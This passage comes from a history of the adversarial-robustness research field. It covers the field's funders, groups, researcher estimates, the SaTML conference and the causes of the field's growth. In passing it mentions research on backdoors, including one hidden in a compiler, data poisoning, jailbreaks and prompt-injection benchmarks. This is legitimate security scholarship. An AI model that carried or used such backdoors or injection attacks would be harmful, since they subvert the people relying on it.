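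ELSA's three research programmes covered technical robustness and security, privacy, and human oversight. Its goals for robustness included provable guarantees. CISPA, the German cybersecurity centre that coordinates ELSA, counted over 220 papers that acknowledged ELSA's support, on topics ranging from robust networks to ethics and AI governance. The network grew to 21 ELLIS units and 47 other partners, according to a page by ELLIS Unit Freiburg.

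The Computer Vision Center's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025) reports that ELSA also gave twelve small companies €60,000 each and paid for researchers to visit one another's institutions.

| Funder or programme | Date | Amount | Share for adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's CTML | October 2018 | $9.98 million | one of three research directions |
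| IARPA's TrojAI | call in May 2019 | no total fixed in the call | none, except as a source of false alarms |
| Open Philanthropy | dated grants from January 2021 to January 2023 | about $5.7 million | nearly all |
| ELSA | August 2022 | about €10 million | part of one of three programmes |

Even if a third of ELSA's and CTML's money went to adversarial examples, these funders together spent only about $12 million on the subject. GARD's estimated total budget for 2019 to 2024 was between about $63 million and $85 million, roughly five to seven times as much, although GARD also paid for work on poisoned data. The list omits many small grants and has no Chinese funder, even though China now produces more articles on the subject than any other country. It is a much better guide to who paid for the American and European groups than to the field's total income.

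### Research groups and careers

The first leaders in adversarial robustness came from other fields. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli in Cagliari and the early Berkeley group came from pattern recognition and computer security. McDaniel was also a security researcher. According to MIT News, Mądry wrote a prize-winning doctoral thesis on graph algorithms, spent a year at Microsoft Research and taught in Lausanne for three years before moving to MIT, where he took up robustness. Brendel's first degree was in physics, and he earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience in 2014. He then joined Bethge's group in Tübingen as a postdoc and had his own team by 2018.

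The next generation learned the subject from these people. Nicolas Papernot earned his doctorate at Penn State with McDaniel, was at Google Brain by 2018 and later became a professor in Toronto. Carlini was Wagner's doctoral student at Berkeley before he went to Google and then Anthropic. Tsipras and Santurkar were Mądry's students at MIT, and both went on to Stanford, where Open Philanthropy supported their work. Unlike the other early groups, Google Brain mainly hired people trained at universities.

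Open Philanthropy funded Raghunathan's postdoctoral research on adversarial robustness at Berkeley in August 2021. After she became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, it gave her a three-year grant for research on adversarial examples. It also gave Xie a second grant, of $114,000, to cover salaries and other costs for two graduate students in his laboratory. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* (2023) dates that award to January 2023.

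By about 2021, the field had professors who trained students, former students who had become professors, and a funder willing to pay for both. This is close to Mullins's last stage, in which a specialty has a regular route into defined roles. But the roles were still only loosely defined, since a computer science department that hired someone known for adversarial examples did not have to replace that person with another specialist.

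Biographies are more often written about people who stayed in the field and did well. They contain little about doctoral students who wrote a paper or two on adversarial examples and then left, though there may have been many more of these students.

### How many people work on the subject

No published count of active researchers seems to exist, but the number of papers allows a rough estimate. The combined lists gave about 2,200 papers a year from 2021 to 2025 and about 2,900 in the latest year. Suppose that each paper has four or five authors, which is common in machine learning:

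2,200 × 4 = 8,800 author places a year

2,900 × 5 = 14,500 author places a year

Some people fill several of these places. A rule of thumb called Lotka's law, after a 1926 study of chemists and physicists, says that the number of people who write n papers is proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there would be 25 with two and 11 with three. If nobody writes more than ten papers a year on the subject, the average author writes about 1.9, which gives between 4,700 and 7,700 different people. About 19% of them would have three papers or more:

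4,700 × 0.19 ≈ 900

7,700 × 0.19 ≈ 1,500

Allowing up to twenty papers a year changes the result only slightly, to between 850 and 1,400. Counting everyone with at least two papers raises it to between 1,700 and 2,700. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 900 to 2,700 regular authors.

The number of regular authors is only a rough guide to the number of staff, because a professor with a large group may put their name on three papers while working mainly on something else, and a doctoral student may spend all year on one. The result also rises in proportion to the assumed number of authors per paper. The lists now include a good deal of work on language models, so the number of people who work mainly on small changes to images must be lower.

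Dedicated funding supported a minority of these people. If Xie's $114,000 covered one year, a graduate student cost about $57,000 a year. At that rate, CTML's $2 million a year would have paid for about 35 students and Open Philanthropy's $1.9 million a year for about 33. TrojAI planned for about 20 posts. GARD's $10 million to $17 million a year would have paid for roughly 65 to 115 people at $150,000 each, a higher rate I assumed because companies did some of the work. The total is about 150 to 200, which is probably too high because postdocs and professors cost more than students, but it is still only about a fifth of the lowest estimate of regular authors. Most of the others must have relied on general research grants, university salaries, company pay or funding from countries missing from the table.

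### Companies and AI laboratories

A few researchers founded companies on the subject. Members of the Cagliari group started Pluribus One, which joined ELSA as a partner alongside their university. The best-known American example is Robust Intelligence, which Yaron Singer and Kojin Oshiba co-founded. RegTech Analyst's *Cisco enhances AI security capabilities with Robust Intelligence acquisition* (2024) puts its funding at $44 million and its value at over $200 million. If the funding figure is right, investors put more money into the company than CTML, Open Philanthropy and ELSA spent combined. But start-ups spend much of their money on sales and product development, so the comparison is a poor guide to research spending.

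Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had already invested in Robust Intelligence when it announced on 26 August 2024 that it would buy the company. SiliconANGLE reported in *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) that the price was undisclosed. Cisco said in *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) that it would build Robust Intelligence's technology into its own security products. The purchase closed that October. Cisco now describes the company's work as the core of two of its AI efforts, and credits the company with automated red teaming and the industry's first "AI Firewall". These products are for companies that deploy AI systems, and robust accuracy on photographs is a small part of what those companies need.

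AI laboratories were hiring robustness researchers by 2018 at the latest, when several reviewers for the NeurIPS security workshop came from Google Brain and DeepMind. These researchers mostly studied image classifiers and published their results. The laboratories now sell chatbots and agents that strangers attack every day, so the same skills have a direct commercial use. OpenAI also pays some academic robustness researchers to red-team its models as freelancers, so some of this work never appears as staff jobs.

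Later funding reflects the move towards language models, although nobody seems to have counted job advertisements to see whether hiring followed. ELSA's follow-on projects include ELLIOT, on large models that handle several kinds of data, and a study with the organization SaferAI on how AI affects cybersecurity risks (ELSA, 2026). The dedicated money for adversarial robustness has largely run out. NSF's budget for Penn State's part of CTML ended in September 2023, GARD ended in 2024, and a three-year grant from August 2021 would have ended in the summer of 2024.

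Some funding for the older questions remains. HigherGov lists a $3.4 million NSF award to the University of Wisconsin for managing the risks of machine learning, which runs until September 2026 and may continue some of CTML's work. NSF also awarded Michigan State University $180,000 for *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks*, which runs from August 2025 to July 2028. If a student costs as much as one of Xie's, the grant would support one graduate student for about three years.

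## The IEEE SaTML conference

When the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded Patrick McDaniel's Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning in 2018, it wanted the center to run an annual conference. In 2022 McDaniel and his former doctoral student Nicolas Papernot invited papers for the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). It is unclear whether this was the conference NSF had in mind. The last marker of an organized field is a publication venue of its own, and SaTML is the best candidate for one.

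A venue in this sense is a regular conference or journal with the field as its main subject. It peer-reviews submissions, has its own programme committee of researchers who decide what to accept, and publishes accepted papers permanently, in archival proceedings if it is a conference. A workshop depends on a larger conference for its date, building and much of its audience, and its papers often do not count as formal publications. A track is a category of papers within a larger conference, and the conference's chairs control its size and can drop it.

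Two older meetings come close to being a conference dedicated to the field. The AISec workshop has its own committee and proceedings, and it had met 18 times by 2025. But ACM still held it alongside its 32nd Conference on Computer and Communications Security that year, so it remains a workshop. Counting it would also date the field's conference to 2008, five years before the field's starting date. The other meeting is the *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*, which has its own volume of PMLR proceedings (2025). The first paper in that volume is about adversarial attacks on financial reporting, but the conference mainly covers using machine learning to protect computers.

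### The call and the first meeting

Papernot (2022) sent the first call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, to a mailing list on 20 May. He and McDaniel chaired the programme committee. They wanted the conference to deepen understanding of vulnerabilities in learning systems and to help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community", which suggests they thought no such community existed yet. They also described the community's goal as trustworthy machine learning, which is much wider than resistance to attack.

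The call listed eleven areas of interest, including new attacks, defenses against them, and verifying the properties of learning systems. It also listed privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and forensic analysis (working out after the fact why a model behaved as it did).

SaTML accepted papers of up to 12 pages, compared with four at the 2018 NeurIPS workshop, and reviewers had about eleven weeks, from 1 September to 15 November. Besides research papers, the organizers invited position papers and "systematization of knowledge" papers, which pull together what is known about an established research area and so require a large existing literature.

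IEEE's full version of the call set strict reviewing rules. Reviewers did not see the authors' names, and they could ask for a major revision and then judge the new version themselves. If another conference had rejected a paper, its authors had to attach the old reviews and explain how they had responded. This last rule helps with the shortage of qualified reviewers that Carlini had described in 2020, because it makes it harder to keep resubmitting a flawed defence until a reviewer misses the flaw. However, it relies on authors to admit the earlier rejection.

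The first edition took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, from 8 to 10 February 2023. According to *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), by the AI company Arthur, whose researchers presented a paper there, it opened with a talk by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon looking back on five years of adversarial machine learning. Kolter discussed an argument he had often heard, that robustness should mean coping with changes in the data and other problems practitioners care about, rather than resisting the worst possible input. He answered with the field's familiar picture of a pig that a model classified as an airplane, arguing that a system that fails at such a basic task, even under attack, has a problem worth fixing.

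Arthur's researchers doubted that people should want machines to imitate human perception so closely, and argued for systems built for specific purposes. This was a different criticism from that of Gilmer and colleagues, who had objected in 2018 that the attackers were unrealistic.

### Four editions

| Edition | Place | Dates | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Raleigh | 8–10 February 2023 | 40 |
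| Second | Toronto | 9–11 April 2024 | 34 |
| Third | Copenhagen | 9–11 April 2025 | roughly 47 to 58 (estimate) |
| Fourth | Munich | 23–25 March 2026 (as scheduled) | possibly 123 |

The places and dates of the first three editions come from dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*, which lists a volume of proceedings for each. The organizers do not seem to have published submission or attendance figures for any edition, so the acceptance rate and audience size are unknown.

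The Copenhagen figure is an estimate based on length. The printed proceedings, *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025), have 1,026 pages in two volumes. Papers averaged 17.6 pages in 2023 and 21.8 in 2024. Dividing 1,026 by these averages gives between 47 and 58 papers. This estimate is slightly too high if the page total includes front matter.

The number of papers at the Munich conference is less certain. According to SaTML's *Program*, written before the event, every accepted submission would have a poster, and the posters are numbered from 1 to 123. If each number is a paper, the conference had tripled in size since 2023. But the first day had only 21 talks, and at that rate three days would have 63. Either about half the papers had no talk, or some of the numbers do not correspond to papers.

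The conference's chairs have changed. Papernot chaired the Toronto edition with Carmela Troncoso of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne. *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, names Rachel Cummings of Columbia University and Konrad Rieck, who leads a machine-learning and security group at BIFOLD, as chairs of the Munich edition. A conference that can replace its founders is more likely to last, and in Mullins's terms its chairs fill a defined role that others can take over.

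It is unclear whether there will be a 2027 edition. Submissions for Munich closed on 24 September 2025, according to IEEE's notice. On the same timetable, submissions for 2027 should already have closed, but no call for them seems to have been published. The organizers may have moved the dates.

### What the conference publishes

The next table sorts all the papers from Raleigh and Toronto by subject to show how much of SaTML is about adversarial robustness. It covers the 40 titles in dblp's *SaTML 2023* (2023) and the 34 in the contents list published by IEEE (2024). Each paper appears once, under the main subject its title suggests.

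| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attacks and robustness to them | 9 | 5 | 14 (19%) |
| Other or unclear kinds of robustness | 3 | 2 | 5 (7%) |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 4 | 6 | 10 (14%) |
| Privacy, including removing data from models | 13 | 12 | 25 (34%) |
| Fairness, explanation and accountability | 9 | 6 | 15 (20%) |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 5 (7%) |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 74 |

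The first row includes papers on adversarial training, black-box attacks and provable guarantees. The second row holds doubtful cases, such as a paper on certified robustness to "real-world distribution shifts", meaning changes in the data that nobody makes on purpose. The share for robustness is 30% in 2023 and 21% in 2024 with the doubtful cases included, and 23% and 15% without them. The drop is only four or five papers and could easily be chance.

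Titles don't always make a paper's topic clear. One 2024 title includes the phrase "robust model versioning" without specifying what the versions should be robust to. Someone else might sort a few papers differently, but not enough to make evasion the largest group. Privacy had more papers than evasion in both years.

The Toronto programme was similar. Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, counts nine sessions of talks on accepted papers, two of them on attacks and defences. One covered attacks on models in use, and the other covered attacks during training, mostly backdoors. In one backdoor paper, the attacker leaves the training data alone and hides the backdoor in the compiler, the software that translates a model's code into machine instructions. The keynote speakers covered watermarks for AI-generated content and auditing AI systems.

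The conference's social media feed, SaTML's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), gives a partial list of the Copenhagen papers. Its posts from the afternoon of 10 April and from 11 April mention 23 papers. About half are mainly about privacy, and three or four concern robustness, including a test of the laser-based detectors used in self-driving cars. Conferences group talks by subject, so the earlier sessions may have included more papers on attacks.

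The abstracts for the first day in Munich cover 21 papers, five of which study attacks that alter a model's input or defences against them. In one of the five, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang try to reduce the data and computing needed for robust training, since RobustBench's record holders had trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures. They choose extra training pictures that lie close to the boundary between classes, and report nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the extra data and about a quarter of the running time.

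Another of the five papers, on proving robustness, reverses the logic of AutoAttack's sequence of attacks. Its method runs several proof techniques in sequence, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and stops as soon as one of them proves a picture is safe. The paper reports savings of up to about 90% in running time.

In a third paper, researchers in Luxembourg tried to give the attacker realistic limits, as Gilmer and colleagues had wanted. They attacked models that detect fraud on Ethereum, a public blockchain, from the pattern of payments between accounts. A fraudster cannot change the model's input numbers directly, but can make real payments that shift them. Against one type of model, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time with two or three payments, which cost a negligible amount compared with the proceeds of the fraud. Another type resisted 85.2% of attacks.

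Six other papers from that day are about language models or products built on them, and several of those are about attacks too. Two deal with prompt injection, one of them co-written by David Wagner, who helped break image defences in 2018. SaTML has moved towards language models, as AISec did.

### Did the subfield get its own conference?

In Toronto, Papernot told Wyllie that it was exciting to see the SaTML community, which had begun at workshops and other conferences, "now have its own home". Arthur's researchers, at the first edition, described SaTML as a conference on "traditional responsible AI topics like fairness and explainability" that also welcomed work on robustness. The difference is understandable, since Papernot had helped create the conference, according to TrustAI Deep Indaba's *Keynote Announcement* (2023), and Arthur's paper was about human values in AI.

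The mix of participants tends to support Papernot's view. Authors in the first two editions include Carlini, Tramèr, and Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack. Daniel Lowd, who had studied evasion of spam filters in 2005, co-wrote a 2023 paper on poisoning. Pavel Laskov, who invited papers for the 2008 journal special issue, is listed as a session chair in the Munich programme. Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that ran DARPA's GARD programme, gave a keynote in Copenhagen. The conference therefore brings together the older security community and researchers who entered the field through deep networks.

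The call for papers has also moved a little towards security. In 2022 it listed "trustworthy data curation" first, and fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability were four separate topics. IEEE's call for 2025 lists new attacks and new defences first. The 2026 call, on SaTML's page *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, also lists them first, puts fairness and interpretability on one line, and drops accountability and transparency. The organizers still use the phrase about a unified community.

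The numbers support Arthur's view. The 12 papers on any kind of robustness at the 2023 conference were about 0.5% of a typical year's output on adversarial examples. The conference has grown since then, but even if all 123 Munich posters were on adversarial examples, they would amount to about 4% of the papers that Waseda University (2026) added to its list in the latest year. If SaTML disappeared, nearly all of the field's papers would still have a venue.

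Most of the work that researchers build on appeared at other conferences. Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues, and Mądry and colleagues all published their main papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients and the AutoAttack paper appeared at ICML, and the paper by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features appeared at NeurIPS. These are among the most cited papers in the field, but they all predate SaTML, so they are not evidence of whether researchers prefer other venues. Two later papers appeared elsewhere when SaTML was an option. Wu, Song and colleagues published their record CIFAR-10 result at AAAI in 2025, and Rando and colleagues published their criticism of language-model research at ICML in 2026. Two papers are weak evidence, and a proper answer would need citation counts by venue for papers published since 2023.

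Large security conferences also publish far more papers than SaTML. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) accepted 211 of 1,311 valid submissions in 2025, according to *NDSS’25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025). Submissions had nearly doubled from 694 a year earlier. If one in five of the accepted papers were about the security of learning systems, NDSS would publish as many papers on that subject as the first SaTML published on all its subjects.

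Authors have good reason to choose the larger conferences, where a paper reaches people outside the field and is easier for employers in other areas to recognise. SaTML's reviewers know the subject, which matters most for defences, because an inexperienced reviewer can miss a weak test. A specialist conference can improve a field's work even if it doesn't attract the most cited papers.

The share of SaTML papers that belong to the field also depends on how broadly the field is defined. In the conference's first two years, 19% of papers were about evasion or robustness to it. Including poisoning and backdoors raises the share to 32%, which was almost the same in each year. Including attacks that steal models or private data, which are also part of adversarial machine learning, raises it to about 43%. The rest are mostly about privacy defences, fairness or explanation.

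SaTML is therefore best described as the conference of a wider area. Attacks on learning systems are its largest theme, and adversarial examples are one part of that theme. SaTML meets every part of the definition except the requirement that adversarial robustness be the main subject. The case for calling it the conference for the wider study of attacks is stronger, but still not clear-cut.

The date of the marker depends on how strictly one applies the word "recurring":

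| Event | Date | Lag from December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First call for papers | 20 May 2022 | 8 years 5 months |
| First conference | 8 February 2023 | 9 years 2 months |
| Second conference | 9 April 2024 | 10 years 4 months |

February 2023 is the most useful date for when the field got its own venue, because the committee, reviewing and proceedings were all in place by then, and the conference was held again in later years. That was five years and two months after the first dedicated workshop with an open call. If the venue must be mainly for adversarial robustness, the field still had none in October 2026, almost 13 years after Szegedy and colleagues released their paper.

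## Why the field organized at this speed, and what the case can predict

By 2016, researchers on adversarial robustness were publishing enough papers to fill a workshop, and in 2017 they held one with an open call. This quick start has six obvious explanations: the boom in deep learning, pictures that anyone could understand, experiments that needed few resources, a single score to improve, a security community that already existed, and support from company laboratories. All six conditions held between 2014 and 2018, when the literature grew fastest, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which ones mattered. Comparisons with neighbouring subjects that lacked some of these conditions are more useful.

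### Which causes mattered

The best evidence that the deep-learning boom sped up the field's organization is the subject's earlier history. Security researchers had studied attacks on spam filters and malware detectors since 2004, but the subject stayed small. Biggio and Roli write that it has drawn "considerable attention" only since 2014. However, the discovery that faint perturbations can fool neural networks and the fast gradient method arrived at about the same time as the new audience, so this comparison cannot separate the boom's effect from theirs.

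Other subjects grew up in the same boom with different results. Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote a review of research areas for a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety, apparently in 2022. One of the areas was anomaly detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Its most cited paper had slightly more than 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. The review describes the areas as follows:

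| Area | People and money | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | numerous researchers | slow |
| Anomaly detection | many researchers, after years of community building | slower still, perhaps because the field is smaller |
| Trojans, or backdoors | about five years old, with much left to do | early, with many easy problems left |
| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | a large community with a lot of funding | has struggled to find a line of attack and missed its own goals |
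| Power-averseness (training models not to seek more power than they need) | a handful of people | almost none, since hardly anyone has tried |

These are judgements by people who work in the area, not measurements. They suggest that the boom made it possible for new subjects to grow but did not determine which ones did.

The pictures helped to explain the subject. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a model labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change nobody could see, the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini said the mistake didn't matter, since nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, but any five-year-old could see it was wrong. Dawn Song said in her talk *Challenges for AI Safety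 in Adversarial Settings* that objects from her group's physical attacks are in the permanent collection of London's Science Museum. DARPA, one of the field's funders, also used a picture of an altered stop sign to announce GARD.

Research on audio offers a partial test of whether pictures helped the field organize quickly. Gradient attacks also work on recordings, yet DARPA noted in 2019 that there was far less research on audio than on images. Pictures may have mattered because a misheard recording is harder to show on a slide, but computer vision was also a much larger area than speech recognition, which could explain the difference by itself. Pictures of fooled classifiers also existed before 2013. Biggio and Roli reprint images from about 2006 in which spammers hid their messages behind random noise so that filters could not read them. Those images look tampered with, and the later ones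 probably impressed people because an altered picture of a cat still looked like an ordinary cat.

There is stronger evidence that the field organized quickly because experiments were easy to run. Attacking a network takes the same kind of calculation as training it. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," Carlini told the alignment researchers. Ordinary software has no such shortcut, so people have to find its faults one by one. He demonstrated this on a defence published that year at a leading security conference. The model was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures, and the designers' own attack raised its accuracy to 100% on a sample instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character of the code, which reversed the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

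An attack experiment needs little equipment and can produce a paper. Zhang (2026) counted more attack papers than defence papers, and argues that researchers test attacks under favourable conditions while holding defences to a standard that few can meet. Experiments were this easy to run mainly on small networks, however. According to Hendrycks, academics rarely studied the robustness of large systems because they lacked the computing power.

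Language models could provide a cleaner test of whether the cost of experiments affects how fast research grows. Trying a jailbreak can take no more than typing a prompt, but a rigorous study of poisoning requires training a model from scratch, which Rando and colleagues say can cost millions of dollars. If cost matters, papers on jailbreaks should have multiplied much faster than papers on poisoning large models. A yearly count of both, starting from the first paper on each, would show whether they did.

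The argument for a single score comes from general advice about machine learning in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, by Hendrycks with drafting help from Thomas Woodside. The article recommends building a benchmark to popularise a new subfield. A good benchmark has a clear floor and ceiling, starts with low scores, includes enough test examples to detect an improvement of one percentage point, and reports as few numbers as possible. The article does not use adversarial robustness as an example, but robust accuracy fits this description well. An undefended network scores about zero on RobustBench, and people can recognise nearly all the pictures.

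The timing fits this explanation less well. RobustBench opened in October 2020, when researchers were already publishing more than 1,500 papers a year, and growth was slower afterwards. Researchers had scores before then, since Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates at a fixed perturbation budget in 2014. But if a score drove the growth, it was mostly one that nobody had checked. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that a narrow focus on benchmark numbers, without rigorous testing, held the field back. The same habit may have made the field grow faster, because weak tests let researchers report improvements that did not exist.

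A research field does not seem to need a single score to grow large. Transparency research has a large community even though it has had trouble settling on an approach. The habit of organizing research around scores was also not unique to adversarial robustness. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research based partly on interviews, traces it to the 1980s, when funding had collapsed and the US government redirected AI research towards measurable progress on military and commercial tasks.

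The security community does little to explain the first wave of papers because, by Biggio and Roli's account, deep learning researchers rediscovered its older results independently. Security researchers had more influence from 2017, when they helped run the workshops and brought the habit of trying to break each other's defences. Counting how often each year's papers cite the pre-2013 security literature would show when the two groups joined.

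Evidence is scarcest for company laboratories. Google Brain, DeepMind and IBM all contributed people or software but did not publish what they spent. A count of company-employed authors across the roughly 300 papers from 2014 to 2017 would be more informative than a list of famous names.

The most convincing explanation on present evidence is that the deep learning boom supplied an audience and many people able to train networks, and that those people could run the attacks with few resources. Pictures of adversarial examples probably did more to attract journalists and funders than to produce papers. The security community and the reliable benchmark arrived too late to start the growth, but both changed later research.

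### Did money lead or follow?

Dedicated funding did not start the field's growth. The National Science Foundation started its grants on the security of learning systems in August 2018, when the number of papers had already been roughly tripling or quadrupling every year for three years. DARPA told applicants to GARD to assume that work would begin on 1 December 2019, and five days before that date Carlini's list already had more than 1,000 papers.

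Funders may have influenced how quickly the field organized. General grants or company budgets paid for most early researchers' salaries, students and computers, and security agencies had supported related work since at least 2006. The acknowledgements in papers from 2014 to 2017 would show how much of the early work depended on public money that was not earmarked for adversarial robustness.

Researchers can also respond to money before it arrives, by choosing topics they expect an agency to fund. This might explain some of the papers from 2019, after DARPA had announced its plans, but not the more than 600 from 2018. Applicants for the Foundation's larger award, announced in October 2018, must have prepared their proposals earlier, but most of them already worked on the subject, so the award followed existing work in their case too.

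About nine in ten of the papers now on the combined list appeared after November 2019, and the order of events in 2018 and 2019 does not show what sustained that later work. Growth slowed after the large programmes began, but it might have slowed more without them. The programmes had a more visible effect on what people studied. For example, they paid for tests with physical objects and for collections of networks with hidden backdoors.

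Funders' influence may also be much older than the field. If the US government taught AI researchers in the 1980s to value measurable tasks, then a problem with a simple error rate had an advantage in 2014 that did not come from any robustness programme. But that influence would have helped every subject with a convenient score, so it cannot explain why this one grew faster than the others.

Money does not reliably produce results. Hendrycks's review lists, without necessarily endorsing, the criticism that DARPA spent several tens of millions of dollars on transparency research and got nothing solid.

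### The argument from this case to other fields

Someone planning a new area of AI research might use adversarial robustness as a timetable. The field had its first dedicated workshop with an open call four years after its founding paper, explicit funding in under five, a standing benchmark in almost seven and a conference, broadly defined, in just over nine. The inference that a new area will take about as long depends on four premises:

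1. December 2013 is the right starting date.
2. A workshop, benchmark or conference means the same thing in the new area.
3. The causes of the growth will be present there too.
4. Nobody chose this case because it succeeded.

The objection to dating the field from 2013 is that the subject goes back to 2004. Dating both fields by the same rule answers this objection for a comparison of their histories, but not for a forecast. In 2013 nobody could know whether the paper by Szegedy and colleagues would start a field or be just another early result, like the 2004 paper on spam. A forecaster looking at a promising new paper can't know this either.

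One way around this is to count from a sign of growth, such as the end of the year in which a field first passes 50 papers. Adversarial robustness did so in 2016. Counting from the end of that year, the workshop came in less than a year, explicit funding within two years, the benchmark in under four and the conference in about six. These intervals are more useful for prediction because an observer could have started counting at the time. But they give no information about areas that never reach 50 papers.

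Research on language models shows that the markers can change meaning. The earliest descriptions of prompt injection that Rando and colleagues cite are from 2022. By 2024 researchers had released AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing attacks on software agents, and JailbreakBench, an open benchmark for jailbreaks. Prompt injection therefore had a shared test after about two years, while image robustness took nearly seven. But the image benchmark let researchers compare defences under one strong attack. Rando and colleagues say the agent environments give precise measurements but are limited, because new tasks take a lot of work to add and the surroundings are simulated. A forecaster can define each marker by what it does, but that makes the marker harder to date.

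Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko helped create RobustBench and then worked on JailbreakBench. Language model researchers did not have to learn from scratch why a shared test is useful, so their subject could organize faster than adversarial robustness had. Because their subject is as much a continuation of the earlier field as a second case, its speed is weak evidence for how long an unrelated area would take.

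Some of the causes that helped the field organize are missing from newer subjects. Research on language models lacks the clear goals and limits on the attacker that image research had, and Schwinn and colleagues add that simple checks for a faulty test also stop working. If an image classifier resists an attacker who can change every pixel without limit, the test must be faulty, because the attacker could substitute a different picture. But a language model may resist an unlimited automatic attack only because the attack software is bad at searching for words.

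Carlini said he could usually tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, but he did not think anyone could do the same for a language model. Papers on attacks against language models have multiplied anyway, so a clear objective may matter more for a field's progress than for its growth. Newer fields can also grow for reasons that did not apply to this one. Millions of people use chatbots, whereas in 2014 few people outside research had any reason to care how a network labelled an image.

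A new field also needs academics who are willing to work on it. Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in a paper on safety research because it was a "nonstarter" for most academics and many people in industry. Adversarial robustness did not face this difficulty, because researchers could accept one reason for studying it and ignore the rest. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives reasons that range from security to measuring progress. An area such as power-averseness, which depends on concern about future systems, may not attract researchers as quickly.

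The premise about selection is the weakest. People ask how adversarial robustness became organized because it did, whereas Mullins expected most groups to fail. The possible error can be quantified with a simple assumption. Suppose that the times which different areas take to organize are independent draws from the same distribution, with areas that never organize counted as taking forever. If someone picked one area at random, the chance that a new one will take longer is one half. If they picked the fastest of n areas, the chance is

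n / (n + 1)

because the new area is equally likely to hold any place in the order and takes less time than the others only if it comes first. For the fastest of ten, that gives 10/11, or about 91%. Nobody has established where adversarial robustness ranks, so the correct figure is unknown, but the more its speed explains why people study it, the further the chance rises above one half.

Part of the answer is to look at slower cases, such as the security research of 2004 to 2012, which dealt with much the same problem and in eight years gained a small workshop but no shared benchmark. Choosing the areas before knowing how they turned out would be better. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, searched for groups of related papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It chose these areas because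 they matter to safety, which makes for a fairer comparison, although all three were already established enough to have names. Dating the same markers in each area would give three cases to compare instead of one.

The first of the four premises can be repaired and the second can be made stricter, but the third holds only in part and the fourth is probably false. The case shows that an AI subfield can go from a founding paper to a dedicated workshop in four years under favourable conditions, but it does not support an estimate of how long a typical subfield takes.

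### Does organization bring results?

A planner who wants a new area to become organized presumably wants it to solve something, which assumes that organized fields make progress. Several people who built this one doubt this. In his talk to the alignment researchers, Carlini said that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress" on one small problem. Song said that progress had been tremendous on attacks but extremely slow on defences, and that the field had no effective general defence. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) says the field appears to be "at an impasse".

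Carlini's evidence was a graph of the best CIFAR-10 scores, which in 2020 had seemed to be heading for about 90% but then levelled off. RobustBench's later scores partly support him, since progress slowed but did not stop. The record rose by about 7.3 percentage points a year from 2017 to 2020 and by about 2.0 a year from 2020 to 2024. The slowdown came while researchers were publishing more papers than ever and had a reliable benchmark for the first time.

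Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, compared the field with two others. Image generators had improved enormously between 2014 and 2022, while adversarial examples looked much the same as in 2013. Cryptographers had needed less than six years to arrive at AES, a standard cipher that he called basically perfect, but robustness researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. The comparison with cryptography is a little unfair, because the designers of a cipher can choose any function that is hard to reverse, whereas a robust network also has to classify images correctly.

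Some of the gains came from outside the field. One of Carlini's slides compares six years of research on training robust networks with a single diffusion model, a type of image generator, and implies that the diffusion model would do better. The later records on RobustBench also depended on huge numbers of synthetic images. Better image generation, which was not organized around robustness, may therefore have contributed as much as the field's own meetings and programmes.

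One clear result of the organized work was better evaluation of defences. Carlini wrote in his slides that researchers had become "really good" at evaluating defences correctly, provided that they tried hard. The guidelines, the standard attack and the published failures all contributed to this, and a community can produce such things more easily than isolated groups can. Knowing that a defence does not work is progress, although DARPA and companies with vulnerable products wanted defences that worked.

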